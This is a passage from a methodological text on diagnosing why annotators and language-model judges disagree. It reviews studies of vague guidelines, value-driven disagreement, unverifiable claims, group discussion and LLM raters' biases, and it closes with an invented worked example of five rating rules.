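|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't. Many people wrongly conclude that the cream works because they notice that 223 is the largest number. As expected, people who were better with numbers got this right more often.

Another version presented the same numbers as crime rising or falling in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. People were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The advantage was about 25 percentage points among people with weak numerical skills and 45 among those with strong ones. Kahan and colleagues concluded that skilled people examined the figures more carefully when the obvious reading was unwelcome.

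Later studies have given mixed results. Kahan and Peters (2017) reported a successful replication. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) gave 746 Western Europeans figures on immigration and found that people's views affected their answers, but found no greater polarisation among the more numerate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large representative American sample. There is therefore better evidence that values can affect how people read figures than that numerical skill makes the effect worse.

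In surveys of Americans, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) found wider political divisions over climate change and human evolution among people with more education and scientific knowledge, but not over genetically modified food. These are correlations, and more educated people may just know better which position their party holds.

An analyst who suspects that values are affecting factual judgements can give raters two items that require the same skill, one on the disputed subject and one on a neutral subject such as the skin cream. If raters can work out that the cream failed but misread the same table when it is about handguns, they have the ability to check the answer, and more training or time is unlikely to make them agree. If they misread both, they probably lack the skill, and learning to compare the rates may reduce their disagreement over handguns.

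## Asking raters for their reasons and letting them discuss

The tests for vagueness, contestedness and unverifiability all require new ratings, and some also require a second guideline or a panel of experts. Before paying for these, an analyst can read the disputed items and judge what divided the raters, ask the raters for their reasons, or let them discuss the items. These methods can help the analyst choose which test to run first, but they rely on people's explanations of the disagreement, which can be wrong.

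### Four lists of causes

People who sort disagreements by cause usually work from a list of possible causes. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) provides one for a task in which raters decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It identifies ten causes from 510 items and groups them into three classes: uncertain sentence meaning, underspecified guidelines and rater behaviour.

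In one item, the first sentence describes 40,000 people squeezing into a place that isn't large enough, and the second states that the place doesn't hold many people. Three raters thought the first implied the second, and two saw a contradiction. Jiang and de Marneffe classify this disagreement under sentence meaning, because "many" has no fixed threshold. They classify disagreement over pairs of questions, such as "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", under underspecified guidelines. The guideline didn't explain how one question could contradict another, and 100 raters split mainly between "neither" (59) and "contradiction" (40).

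These two classes are hard to separate. For example, raters disagree about whether "some" means "not all". Jiang and de Marneffe count that as uncertain meaning, but a guideline could tell raters which reading to assume, so it is also a gap in the rule.

*Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023) sorts disagreements about offensive language into four main causes: sloppy rating, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Subjectivity was the most common. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) notes that the four are divided into 13 finer causes. Xu and Jurgens object that the list treats bias as a property of the text, inferred from a divisive topic, rather than as something to measure in the rater. Someone sorting the reply on assisted dying might call it subjective because the topic is divisive, even if the raters had split over whether the guideline covered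 legal advice.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied raters choosing between two chatbot replies. The raters diverged on about 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in another. They sorted samples of these disagreements into ten causes. The most common was the length of the replies, which played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first collection and 44% in the second. Errors in the replies played a part in 14% and 24%. The shares add up to just over 160% in each collection, so disagreements had more than one cause on average.

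Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements came from individual preferences rather than rater error, but they inferred the causes from the texts. In one pair of replies about gold and silver necklaces, one reply has 356 words and the other has 53. Length is the obvious explanation for the disagreement, though a rater might have rejected the longer reply because of a mistake in it. And if the guideline doesn't mention length, a disagreement over length is partly the result of that gap in the guideline.

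The most general list comes from Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

- Error: the rater didn't follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't contain enough information to settle the label.
- Impossibility: the item doesn't contain enough information.
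- Subjectivity: the label depends on values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions.
- Identity: the rater doesn't belong to the population whose judgement the project wants, as when a language model answers a question about human preferences.

This list separates a vague rule from missing context more clearly than the others. But Harvey and colleagues suggest better instructions and revised labels for both ambiguity and subjectivity. On a contested question, better instructions may only tell raters which side to take.

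The table shows where the three difficulties fit in each list.

| List | Vagueness | Contestedness | Unverifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and de Marneffe | Underspecified guidelines | None | None |
| Sandri and colleagues | No separate category | Subjectivity | No separate category |
| Zhang and colleagues | No separate category | Reply style, refusals | Errors, in part |
| Harvey and colleagues | Ambiguity | Subjectivity | Identity, in part |

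Zhang and colleagues do have a category called task underspecification, but it refers to unclear requests from users, which is closer to missing context.

Unverifiable judgements fit Harvey and colleagues' categories worst. The nearest category for the split over the two medicines is identity, if the project wanted pharmacists all along. The split isn't error, ambiguity, impossibility or subjectivity as they define them. Their remedy for identity is to filter out the wrong raters, but giving lay raters a drug database would be cheaper.

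### How well sorters agree

Sorting disagreements by cause is itself a rating task, so the people doing it also disagree. Three of the researchers behind *Diverging Preferences* independently sorted 50 new disagreements from each collection. Kappa was 0.59 and 0.58 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Alpha, with credit for partly matching sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. The three had helped write the list of causes, so other people might agree less.

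*Different Tastes of Entities* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) examines disagreements between raters who marked each name in a text as a person, a place, an organisation or something else. Two assessors sorted 50 English disagreements by cause, as unclear text, guideline changes or rater error, and agreed with a kappa of 0.62. With so few items, that figure is imprecise. If the causes were as common as in the study's larger English sample, the 95% interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.9.

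The assessors had the most trouble with cases where a rater had lacked information. For example, "William Hill" could mean a businessman or the betting company he founded. The assessors were supposed to call the case an error if the rater should have known which was meant, and unclear if the text gave too little information to tell. An analyst faces the same choice between unverifiability, which calls for a better-informed rater, and missing context, which calls for more text.

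Even with a good kappa, many of the items sorted into the rarer causes are misclassified. Suppose 140 of 200 disputed items are vague, 40 are contested and 20 are unverifiable. Suppose also that a sorter identifies the cause correctly 90% of the time and that its mistakes are split equally between the other two causes.

| Sorted as | Truly vague | Truly contested | Truly unverifiable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
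| Vague | 126 | 2 | 1 | 129 |
| Contested | 7 | 36 | 1 | 44 |
| Unverifiable | 7 | 2 | 18 | 27 |

Two sorters this accurate would have a kappa of about 0.64 if they made their mistakes independently. But a third of the items sorted as unverifiable don't belong there, and the count of unverifiable items is 35% too high. Sorters who make the same mistakes could reach the same kappa while being less accurate.

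Peng and colleagues also sorted larger samples in three languages, with one assessor for each.

| Comparison | Disagreements | Guideline change | Rater error | Unclear text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, original labels and a later revision | 200 | 80% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Danish, two published versions | 118 | 52.5% | 41.5% | 6% |
| Bavarian, two independent raters | 64 | 17.2% | 67.2% | 15.6% |

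The revision deliberately changed some rules, for example by labelling national sports teams as organisations instead of places. Even clear rules will produce different labels if they give different instructions, so the 80% doesn't mean that the English guideline was vague. Before looking for vagueness, an analyst should check that all the raters used the same version of the guideline.

The comparison between languages is also uncertain, because the same kind of disagreement could be classified differently in each. When a Bavarian text mentioned the supermarket Edeka as a destination, one rater labelled it a place and the other an organisation. The assessor classified this as an error under the Bavarian guideline, but Peng and colleagues note that in English it would have counted as a guideline change.

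### What raters give as their reasons

Raters know reasons for their own judgements that someone sorting the disagreements can only guess. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) gave crowd workers six possible reasons for a disagreement. Three match vague, contested and unverifiable judgements: people may define the category differently, the answer may depend on personal taste, or someone with more expertise may see something the worker can't. The other three were missing context, contradictory evidence in the text and details that are easy to overlook.

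Some workers decided whether an Amazon review was sarcastic, with no definition of sarcasm. Others decided whether a sentence stated that a certain person had lived or died in a certain place, with an official definition on the screen. The table gives the reasons that differed significantly between the two tasks.

| Reason | When asked | Person and place | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Before discussion | 49% | 4% |
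| Contradictory evidence | Before discussion | 18% | 43% |
| Missing context | After discussion | 24% | 4% |
| Contradictory evidence | After discussion | 11% | 23% |
| Fuzzy definition | After discussion | 28% | 43% |

Workers blamed a fuzzy definition more often in the task that had no definition, so their reasons are somewhat informative. The 49% for missing context is more puzzling, because the instructions for that task told workers not to fill in missing information. If a sentence didn't establish that someone had lived in a place, the answer was no. Many workers noticed a real gap in the text but apparently missed the rule for handling it. An analyst who took their reason at face value would look for longer extracts, when a more prominent instruction might have been enough.

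Workers were also poor at predicting when others would disagree. In the task about people and places, they scored 61% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and on sarcasm they did no better than chance. Asking for reasons works even less well when raters don't realise there is anything to report. Someone who confidently reads "offensive" as including quotations won't complain that the definition is vague, and someone who trusts a fluent reply about two medicines won't ask for a pharmacist. A reason that several raters give independently is therefore worth following up, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the problem is absent.

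Asking for reasons can also change the ratings. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested workers on difficult sentences about where people had lived. Workers who had to justify each answer were right 66% of the time, even before they saw anyone else's argument, compared with 59% for workers who only gave answers. The researchers couldn't rule out that this was because different kinds of workers had stayed in the two groups. Still, it is safer to ask only a random half of the raters for reasons and use the other half's ratings to measure disagreement.

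### When discussion settles a disagreement

Schaekermann and colleagues then had the workers discuss their disagreements. They recruited 316 people and put them in online groups of three, each with one dissenter. Many workers took part in several groups. After some people dropped out between stages, 308 usable groups remained. Of these, 206 had two workers against one and 102 had one on each side.

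The discussion had four stages, an hour apart:

1. Each worker labelled ten texts alone.
2. The group discussed the texts on which its members disagreed, using pseudonyms in a text chat.
3. The discussion continued, and each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable", and gave reasons for the disagreement.
4. The workers saw one another's final answers.

A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group chose the same label. To find out what affected resolution, the researchers focused on the ten most disputed texts in each task, which up to 16 separate groups discussed. Groups were less likely to resolve a case when more of their members called it subjective, fuzzily defined or contradictory.

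The published model gives a rough estimate of the size of these effects. Suppose a group would have a 60% chance of resolving a case if nobody gave any of these reasons. That chance would fall to about 15% if everyone called the case subjective, and to about 25% if everyone blamed a fuzzy definition or contradictory evidence.

These figures may exaggerate how well reasons predict the outcome, because workers gave them after the discussion. A group that had argued for two rounds without agreeing might well conclude that the question was subjective. Reasons collected before the discussion would be better evidence. Workers also earned a bonus when everyone in their group voted for the correct answer, so they had some incentive to agree.

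Groups resolved disagreements about sarcasm slightly more often than disagreements about where people lived, after allowing for the other factors, but the difference wasn't significant. In the task with a definition, one worker commented that the group could refer to it and "That made the answer clear." Workers on the sarcasm task complained that they had no instructions on what counted as sarcastic.

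A group in that position can agree on a meaning for one review, but it can't change the guideline. The next group may choose another meaning, so groups can still disagree with each other even when each is unanimous. Discussion can show which word needs defining, but somebody with authority over the guideline then has to define it for everyone. Chen and Zhang's groups at least proposed rules for other raters to use.

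On 25 sentences with known answers, workers were more accurate after discussing their disagreements than before. They also did better than two smaller groups who reconsidered their answers without talking, one of which had seen how others voted. So the improvement probably came from the arguments and not just from reconsidering.

When groups did agree, however, they were less likely to be right if more of their members thought the case needed expertise. We would expect this if the judgements were unverifiable for the raters, since three people who don't know a fact can't learn it from each other. But the evidence is weak, because it comes from the resolved cases among the 25 with known answers, and the 95% interval for the effect ranges from almost nothing to enormous.

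Groups that blamed missing context were *more* likely to reach the right answer. Perhaps once workers noticed that the sentence left something out, they knew to follow the instruction not to fill gaps.

### Sleep technologists resolve every case

Experts can discuss cases using knowledge that crowd workers lack. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, in *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, had three certified sleep technologists divide recordings of sleeping patients into 30-second pieces and assign each piece to a stage of sleep. They disagreed on 29% of 1,920 pieces. They then met to discuss 30 of the disputed pieces, with no time limit and the option to call any case irresolvable, and reached a unanimous decision on all 30.

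The discussions revealed causes of disagreement that could not be seen from the labels alone. Some pieces contained more than one stage of sleep, and the technologists disagreed about which was dominant. A clearer rule might reduce these borderline disagreements. In other cases, they had set their screens to different scales, so the same brain waves looked larger to one than to another. This can be fixed without a new guideline or more training. Three of the 30 disagreements disappeared once the group had settled an earlier piece of the same recording, because the later label depended on the earlier one.

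Unanimity doesn't show that all three experts were convinced. The final decisions agreed moderately with the original labels of two technologists (kappas of 0.63 and 0.50), but hardly at all with those of the third (0.02). The third technologist may have recognised a series of mistakes or given way to the other two. The group wasn't simply following the majority, since its decisions had a kappa of only 0.54 with the original majority vote, but people can also defer to whoever is most senior or confident. There was no independent record of the true sleep stages, and the published account doesn't include private ratings after the meeting.

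### Persuasion and deference

Schaekermann and colleagues tested whether crowd workers conformed to the majority. Groups that initially split two against one adopted the majority's original answer about as often as not. From this, the researchers concluded that their procedure discouraged groupthink.

The test can't support that conclusion, because "anything else" includes cases that the group failed to resolve. Suppose 68 of 136 groups adopt the majority's answer, 60 stay divided and eight adopt the dissenter's answer. This would pass the test, although the majority prevailed in 68 of the 76 groups that agreed. A majority may also prevail because it has better arguments. Groups split two against one resolved fewer cases than groups split one against one, which is stronger evidence against simple majority pressure.

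Groups resolved more cases when one member wrote much more than another, which might mean that those who wrote less gave in. But the agreements in these groups were also more often correct, so the person who wrote the most may have known the answer.

An argument can persuade people without being sound. In an early version of MicroTalk, Drapeau and colleagues found that almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. In a later experiment, workers changed their answer 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading one by the researchers, but the share of changes towards the right answer was no different. The study didn't show that workers became better at telling which arguments to accept.

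In the main experiment, workers who justified their answers and then read an opposing argument reached 71% accuracy, compared with 59% for those who only answered. But the right answer for every test sentence was yes, the person had lived in the place. Anything that made workers more likely to say yes would have raised their score, so the experiment can't fully separate better judgement from a shift towards yes.

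Asking raters again in private is a more direct check for deference. They should record their own labels, discuss the items, and then rate them again alone about a week later, with no reward for agreeing. The table gives invented figures for pairwise disagreement among raters who discussed three kinds of reply in small groups.

| Replies | Before discussion | In front of the group | In private, same group | In private, different groups |
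|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted slur | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Assisted dying | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Two medicines | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

All three discussions looked equally successful at the time. On assisted dying, most of the agreement disappeared once raters were alone, so they had probably deferred to the group. On the quoted slur, members of each group still agreed a week later, but different groups had settled on different readings of the rule. On the two medicines, agreement lasted and extended across groups. This would happen whether the raters had found the right answer or had all accepted the same plausible but misleading argument, and only a reference answer can show which.

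Raters may also repeat the group's answer because they remember it. The private session should therefore include some similar replies that nobody discussed. A comparison group should rate everything twice without discussion, because some labels will change anyway.

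## Using language models as raters

Every test so far takes raters' time, and language models are much cheaper. Seven models could judge all 45 disputed replies under ten drafts of a rule, probably for less than the cost of one human panel. Whether the results help depends on why the models disagree. People differ in their values, knowledge and attention, whereas models differ in the text they learned from and how their developers tuned them. A split between two models over assisted dying may reflect their developers' training choices and reveal little about how the public divides.

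### How much of a model's score comes from the text

Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from seven companies read 1,946 earnings calls, in which analysts question a company's managers. Each model scored every call on 13 measures under identical instructions. On average across the measures, 34.4% of the variance in scores came from differences between texts that the models agreed on, 33.4% came from some models scoring higher overall, and 32.2% was the remainder. These shares varied widely between measures.

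| Measure | Variance due to the text | Average correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 74% | 0.85 |
| Integrity of the company's culture | 13% | 0.32 |
| Share of specific words | 4% | 0.23 |
| All 13 | 34.4% | 0.52 |

Because models differ so much in strictness, an analyst should compare their rankings as well as their raw scores. Averaging the seven models' scores ranked the calls fairly reliably on most measures, meaning that another seven similar models would probably rank them similarly.

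If unclear language in the calls caused the models to disagree, people should have disagreed about the same calls. Boustanifar and Mansouri found no significant relationship between the models' disagreement and five later outcomes, including the spread of analysts' earnings forecasts and trading volume. They think this suggests that much of the disagreement is specific to the models. The test is indirect, though, because analysts forecast earnings and don't rate how clearly a manager spoke. They also averaged disagreement over all 13 measures, so noise in one could hide real ambiguity in another. A better test would have people score the same calls on the same measures.

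### Models as cheap readers of a rule

In one call, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 for political risk and Alibaba's scored it 0, although both models' explanations mentioned the tariffs. The models seem to have differed on whether a tariff counts as a political risk. A similar ambiguity divided the Thai bar examiners, and whoever wrote the models' instructions could resolve this one by adding a sentence.

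A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its label, so Oesterling and colleagues infer each rater's policy from the labels alone. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the words and phrases in a collection of chatbot replies that bear on safety. After merging similar entries, the researchers had 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Software marks which concepts appear in each reply, about ten on average.
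3. For each rater, a simple model learns to predict the labels from the concepts. One version adds up weights, and another learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B, or if C".
4. The analyst compares two raters by listing the concepts or rules that only one of their policies uses.

To test the method, the researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another. The two inferred policies differed accordingly. The researchers also edited replies to remove whatever had led a policy to predict "unsafe", and the real rater's new label matched the prediction in most cases. Some of the edits only added a disclaimer.

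The inferred policies are less accurate than the paper's headline figure of over 80% suggests. For replies about drugs and weapons, they exceeded 80% accuracy for three of the five model raters. In a second collection, they exceeded it for none, and the rule-based version identified only 48% to 62% of the replies that each rater had called unsafe.

Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what raters disagree about "but not why". If one policy treats quoted slurs as unsafe and another doesn't, the guideline may be vague or the raters may hold different values. Two different sets of rules can also produce the same labels, so a difference between policies doesn't always mean a disagreement. The method is most useful for grouping disputed items before testing them for vagueness.

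Their finding that pairs of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of replies has a similar limit. It covers only the part of the BeaverTails collection about drugs, weapons and banned substances, and that collection came without a detailed guideline. The models had to supply their own standard, so the figure doesn't show how much they would disagree under a well-written rule.

### Refining a rule until models agree

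A team could revise a rule repeatedly until several models apply it alike. Oesterling and colleagues cite He, Nadeem and colleagues' *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for approaches to resolving this kind of ambiguity. A team can also test a draft rule by writing borderline items and seeing where the models label them differently. One such item might be a reply that quotes a slur partly to explain it and partly to mock someone.

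But models can disagree even when a rule is clear. One of Boustanifar and Mansouri's 13 measures required models to count names, dates, sums of money and other specific terms, then divide by the total number of words. Models agreed least on this measure. Their median count of specific terms ranged from 12 to 100, and some models put the number of words in a call at a tenth of the true figure while another more than doubled it. Substituting the correct number of words raised the average correlation from 0.23 to 0.47. Much of the disagreement therefore came from miscounting words, which can be fixed with a word counter rather than a longer definition.

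Newer models agree more closely. When Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated the task on 250 calls with 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, the correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.37 to 0.61, which is still low for a counting task.

Models can also come to agree on wrong answers. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) broke rules into separate conditions and asked four models whether a fixed procedure could settle each condition or it needed judgement. For example, a fixed procedure can check whether logs are kept for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" needs judgement. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1.

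Rhodes then replaced the short guideline with a longer one containing a decision procedure and eight worked examples. The share of conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the EU AI Act and from 52% to 32% for guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers. Across the two sources, the models became unanimous on 71 conditions that had previously split them. The table shows how often different ways of answering those 71 matched the reference labels.

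| Answer | Matched the reference |
|---|---|
| Majority of the models, short guideline | 49.3% |
| All four models, longer guideline | 57.7% |
| "Checkable" every time | 74.6% |

The longer guideline improved accuracy a little, but always answering "checkable" would have done better. In 29 of the 30 errors, the models agreed that a checkable condition needed judgement. When Rhodes swapped in eight other correct examples, the models agreed on a partly different set of conditions, and the new consensus was right 75.9% of the time. The choice of examples therefore seems to have affected what the models agreed on. A team that looked only at agreement would have rated both guidelines a success. The exact percentages are uncertain because another model supplied the reference labels.

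Models may also read a word differently from the people who will use the rule. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models answer ten questions about social media comments that people had already rated. Allowing for each model's overall strictness, the models tended to be less likely than people to say that a comment dehumanised someone or called for genocide, and more likely to call it hate speech. The examples suggest that models took the more extreme terms literally. Clarifying "dehumanise" until models agree on it may therefore not fix the problem people had with the word.

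### Repeating a rating when the rater is a model

Asking the same person twice measures chance and carelessness, but this test can reveal very little about a model. Three unchanged models in Rhodes's study, each set to choose its most likely answer, repeated 97 to 99% of their labels months later.

Changing the wording but not the meaning is a harder test. Rhodes put conditions into neutral templates and counted how often each model contradicted its own label.

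| Model | Conditions that had split the models | Clear conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% |

GPT-4o's and Opus's labels on disputed conditions depended heavily on phrasing, so a single label from either model was unreliable. The other two models did not show this pattern.

The order of the questions can matter too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed it, four of the nine models became significantly less likely to choose grades indicating more hateful content. For one of them, the odds of moving up a grade fell by nearly half. The four scored lowest on a general index of capability.

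Models don't seem to agree more when they report high confidence. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's study, the average correlation between models was 0.52 over all the calls, 0.48 over those where both models reported relatively high confidence, and 0.33 under the strictest definition of high confidence.

### Agreement among models on contested questions

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with three human raters on 1,182 chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters of each kind.

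| What they rated | Two models | Two people | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Whether the answer contained hallucinations (made-up content) | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two questions, models agreed with each other about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. An analyst who saw only the models' scores would have no sign of this. If r_MM, r_PP and r_MP are the correlations in the table's three columns, then

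r_MP / √(r_MM × r_PP)

estimates how closely the view that models share matches the view that people share. It assumes that each rater's individual quirks are independent. The results are 0.58 for language, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.83 for the task's requirements.

Averaging more models removes their individual quirks but not this gap. Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one of the three people at a time, then compared that person and the models with the average of the other two people. On the question about the task's requirements, an average of two models correlated with that pair at least as well as the third person did. On the other two questions, the researchers estimate that no number of similar models would match the third person. For hallucinations the estimated shortfall is tiny, with a correlation of about 0.43 for an unlimited number of models and 0.44 for the third person.

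Mukherjee and colleagues call the first two questions subjective and the third verifiable. But whether an answer contains made-up content is largely a question of fact, so that gap may arise because the models, the people or both couldn't check the claims. Because only one of the three questions counts as verifiable, it's hard to know whether verifiability explains its better result. In Bengali, models agreed with each other much more than with people, but in Telugu they agreed with each other barely more than with people.

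The models also used less of the scale than people did. Their scores were 73% as spread out as one person's for language, 78% for hallucinations and 69% for the task's requirements. The verifiable question had the narrowest spread, so an analyst can't take bunched scores as a sign that a question is contested.

### Counting the dimensions of human disagreement

Mukherjee and colleagues propose a way to predict from human ratings alone where models will do badly. It estimates how many independent patterns are needed to describe the raters' scores:

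d = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount of variation that follows one pattern. If three raters' scores always rise and fall together, one pattern accounts for all the variation and d is 1. If their scores are equally spread out and unrelated, d is 3. Because d can't exceed the number of raters, three raters can't reveal more than three independent viewpoints, even if the population has more. The published values were about 2.1 for the task's requirements and 2.4 for the other two questions.

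With three raters, this measure adds little to an ordinary correlation. If their scores are equally spread out and every pair correlates at r, the formula becomes

d = 3 / (1 + 2r²)

The human correlations in the table give 2.07 for the task's requirements and about 2.4 for each of the others, almost exactly the published values. The paper acknowledges that the measure also depends on how much raters agree. Three people guessing at random would also score 3, so a high value doesn't show whether the judgement is contested or the raters are guessing.

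### When models react differently to different groups

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether a model's strictness depends on whom a comment targets. They used a Rasch model, which puts comments, questions and raters on one scale. It describes the odds that a rater chooses one grade over the next less hateful grade:

log(odds) = θ − δ − α − τ − β

Here θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how hard it is to get a "yes" to the question, α is how strict the rater is about what counts as hateful, and τ is the threshold for the higher grade. β is a further adjustment specific to the rater and the group the comment targets. If β is zero for every group, the rater applies the same standard to all of them.

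Nine models and 14 groups gave 126 adjustments, of which 82 were significant. Chance would produce only about 13 significant adjustments, even at the loosest level the paper marks (p < 0.1). All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general strictness predicted, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily.

A pattern like this among people would suggest different values or experiences, but in models it may come from training data or a company's safety rules. The comment scores also came from human raters. If those raters underrated attacks on Muslims, all nine models would look oversensitive even if they were right. Comparing the models with each other avoids this problem. The more capable models generally had a higher threshold for flagging comments about Black people than the less capable ones.

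All nine models also flagged comments more readily than the median human rater did. A panel of these models would therefore tend to overstate how many people object to a comment, and adding more such models wouldn't supply the missing views.

### When models share an error

Models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers tune them with similar methods. If many web pages wrongly say that two medicines are safe together, several models may repeat the claim. Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent answers. In Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of scores for health advice, each of the three most similar pairs contained models from two different companies.

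Rhodes's study shows both opposite errors and shared ones. The models disagreed about which conditions from regulations could be checked and which needed judgement. GPT-4o labelled 41 of the 231 conditions checkable, while Llama labelled 145, including all but two of GPT-4o's. On 73 conditions from the rules of an AI agent that handles credit, GPT-4o labelled more conditions checkable than Llama did, 62 compared with 48. A team that chose GPT-4o for its caution on regulations would have been wrong to rely on that caution for the agent's rules.

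Of those 73 conditions, 24 needed judgement. Opus wrongly classified seven of them (29%) as checkable, Llama 46%, Sonnet 62% and GPT-4o 71%. If these errors had been independent, all four models would have misclassified the same condition only once or twice, but they did so seven times. Opus made the fewest of these errors, and the other three models shared all of them.

One rule barred the agent from recording a customer's consent unless the customer had explicitly given it. The record has a consent field, but the agent fills it in, so checking the field would only show what the agent had written.

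Rhodes stresses that the models gave firm, opposite answers instead of expressing doubt. But the instructions didn't allow hedging, so the answers don't show how certain the models were. The models also didn't lean in opposite directions on 53 whole FINRA rules sorted by one person, where all four leaned towards calling checkable rules matters of judgement.

A condition that needs judgement isn't necessarily unverifiable in the sense used for the two medicines. "Adequate disclosure" may be vague or contested instead, and a laboratory test might settle a question that a simple program can't. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well models recognise unverifiable claims. It gives a better reason not to let a model decide alone which questions don't need a human rater.

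Agreement with another model can't serve as a reference answer. Rhodes had models write small checking programs and tested how well each program matched a model's verdicts. Programs that matched on the first set of cases usually matched on new cases too, but this did little to show which conditions were really checkable.

### Dividing the work between models and people

| Purpose | What models can screen | What still needs people or outside evidence |
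|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Draft rules and items near their edges | Whether fresh human raters agree more under the new rule |
| Chance and carelessness | Labels that change with wording or question order | How often people change their own answers |
| Contestedness | Subjects on which models' labels differ | Whether people with different values disagree |
| Unverifiability | Claims on which models give different answers | Reference answers, including for claims on which models agree |

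Models are most useful for vagueness because a team can use them to discard bad drafts of a rule before paying people to test any. Suppose five models judge 60 replies under each of ten drafts, producing 3,000 labels. The team keeps the draft whose labels best match those it recorded in advance. Twenty people then rate the 60 replies, ten using the old rule and ten using the new one, which takes 1,200 human ratings. Testing all ten drafts this way would take at least 6,600, even if every draft were compared with the same old-rule group.

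Models can help choose subjects for the human study of contestedness, but their agreement is no reason to skip a subject. All the models might approve of the reply on assisted dying because their developers trained them to give lawful information. A team that wants to use models as raters should first have several models and at least three people rate the same items. For each rule, it can then compare agreement among the models, among the people, and between the two groups.

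When a claim is hard to verify, a model connected to a drug database may find the answer faster than a lay rater with a search engine. Someone still has to check the model's answers against an independent reference, including on claims where every model agrees.

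## A worked diagnosis of five rules

An invented study can show how the results of the separate tests fit together. In it, raters give yes-or-no judgements of chatbot replies under five rules, with 40 replies for each rule. The 40 lay raters come in equal numbers from two groups with different moral and political values. A random half of each group gets the old guideline, and the other half gets a new, clearer one. Those with the new guideline judge some replies again two weeks later. For each rule, ten experts, five from each value group, also judge the replies with the new guideline and can look things up.

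The table gives pairwise disagreement. The last four columns all come from raters with the new guideline.

| Rule | Old guideline | New guideline | Within groups | Across groups | Repeat | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not lecture the user | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Treats abortion fairly | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| The statistics are correct | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
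| Suitably cautious medical advice | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| The code has no hidden defect | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The new-guideline figure gives equal weight to pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups, so it is the average of the next two columns. For abortion, that is (0.18 + 0.58)/2 = 0.38. Both guideline columns come from fresh raters, so the falls can't be due to the team picking replies that happened to split an earlier panel.

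The team also has reference answers for the two factual rules. On the statistics, the lay majority judges 24 of the 40 replies correctly (60%) and the expert majority 38 (95%). On the code, the lay majority judges 22 correctly (55%) and the expert majority 37 (93%).

### Splitting the disagreement into four parts

The analyst can divide each starting figure by subtracting one column from another:

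old = (old − new) + (new − within groups) + (within groups − repeat) + repeat

For the rule on medical advice, the parts are 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12, 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08, and the remaining 0.10.

| Rule | Old minus new | New minus within groups | Within groups minus repeat | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not lecture the user | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Treats abortion fairly | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
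| The statistics are correct | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Suitably cautious medical advice | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| The code has no hidden defect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

"Old minus new" is the drop in disagreement under the clearer guideline, so a large value supports a diagnosis of vagueness. It would be negative if the new wording had increased disagreement.

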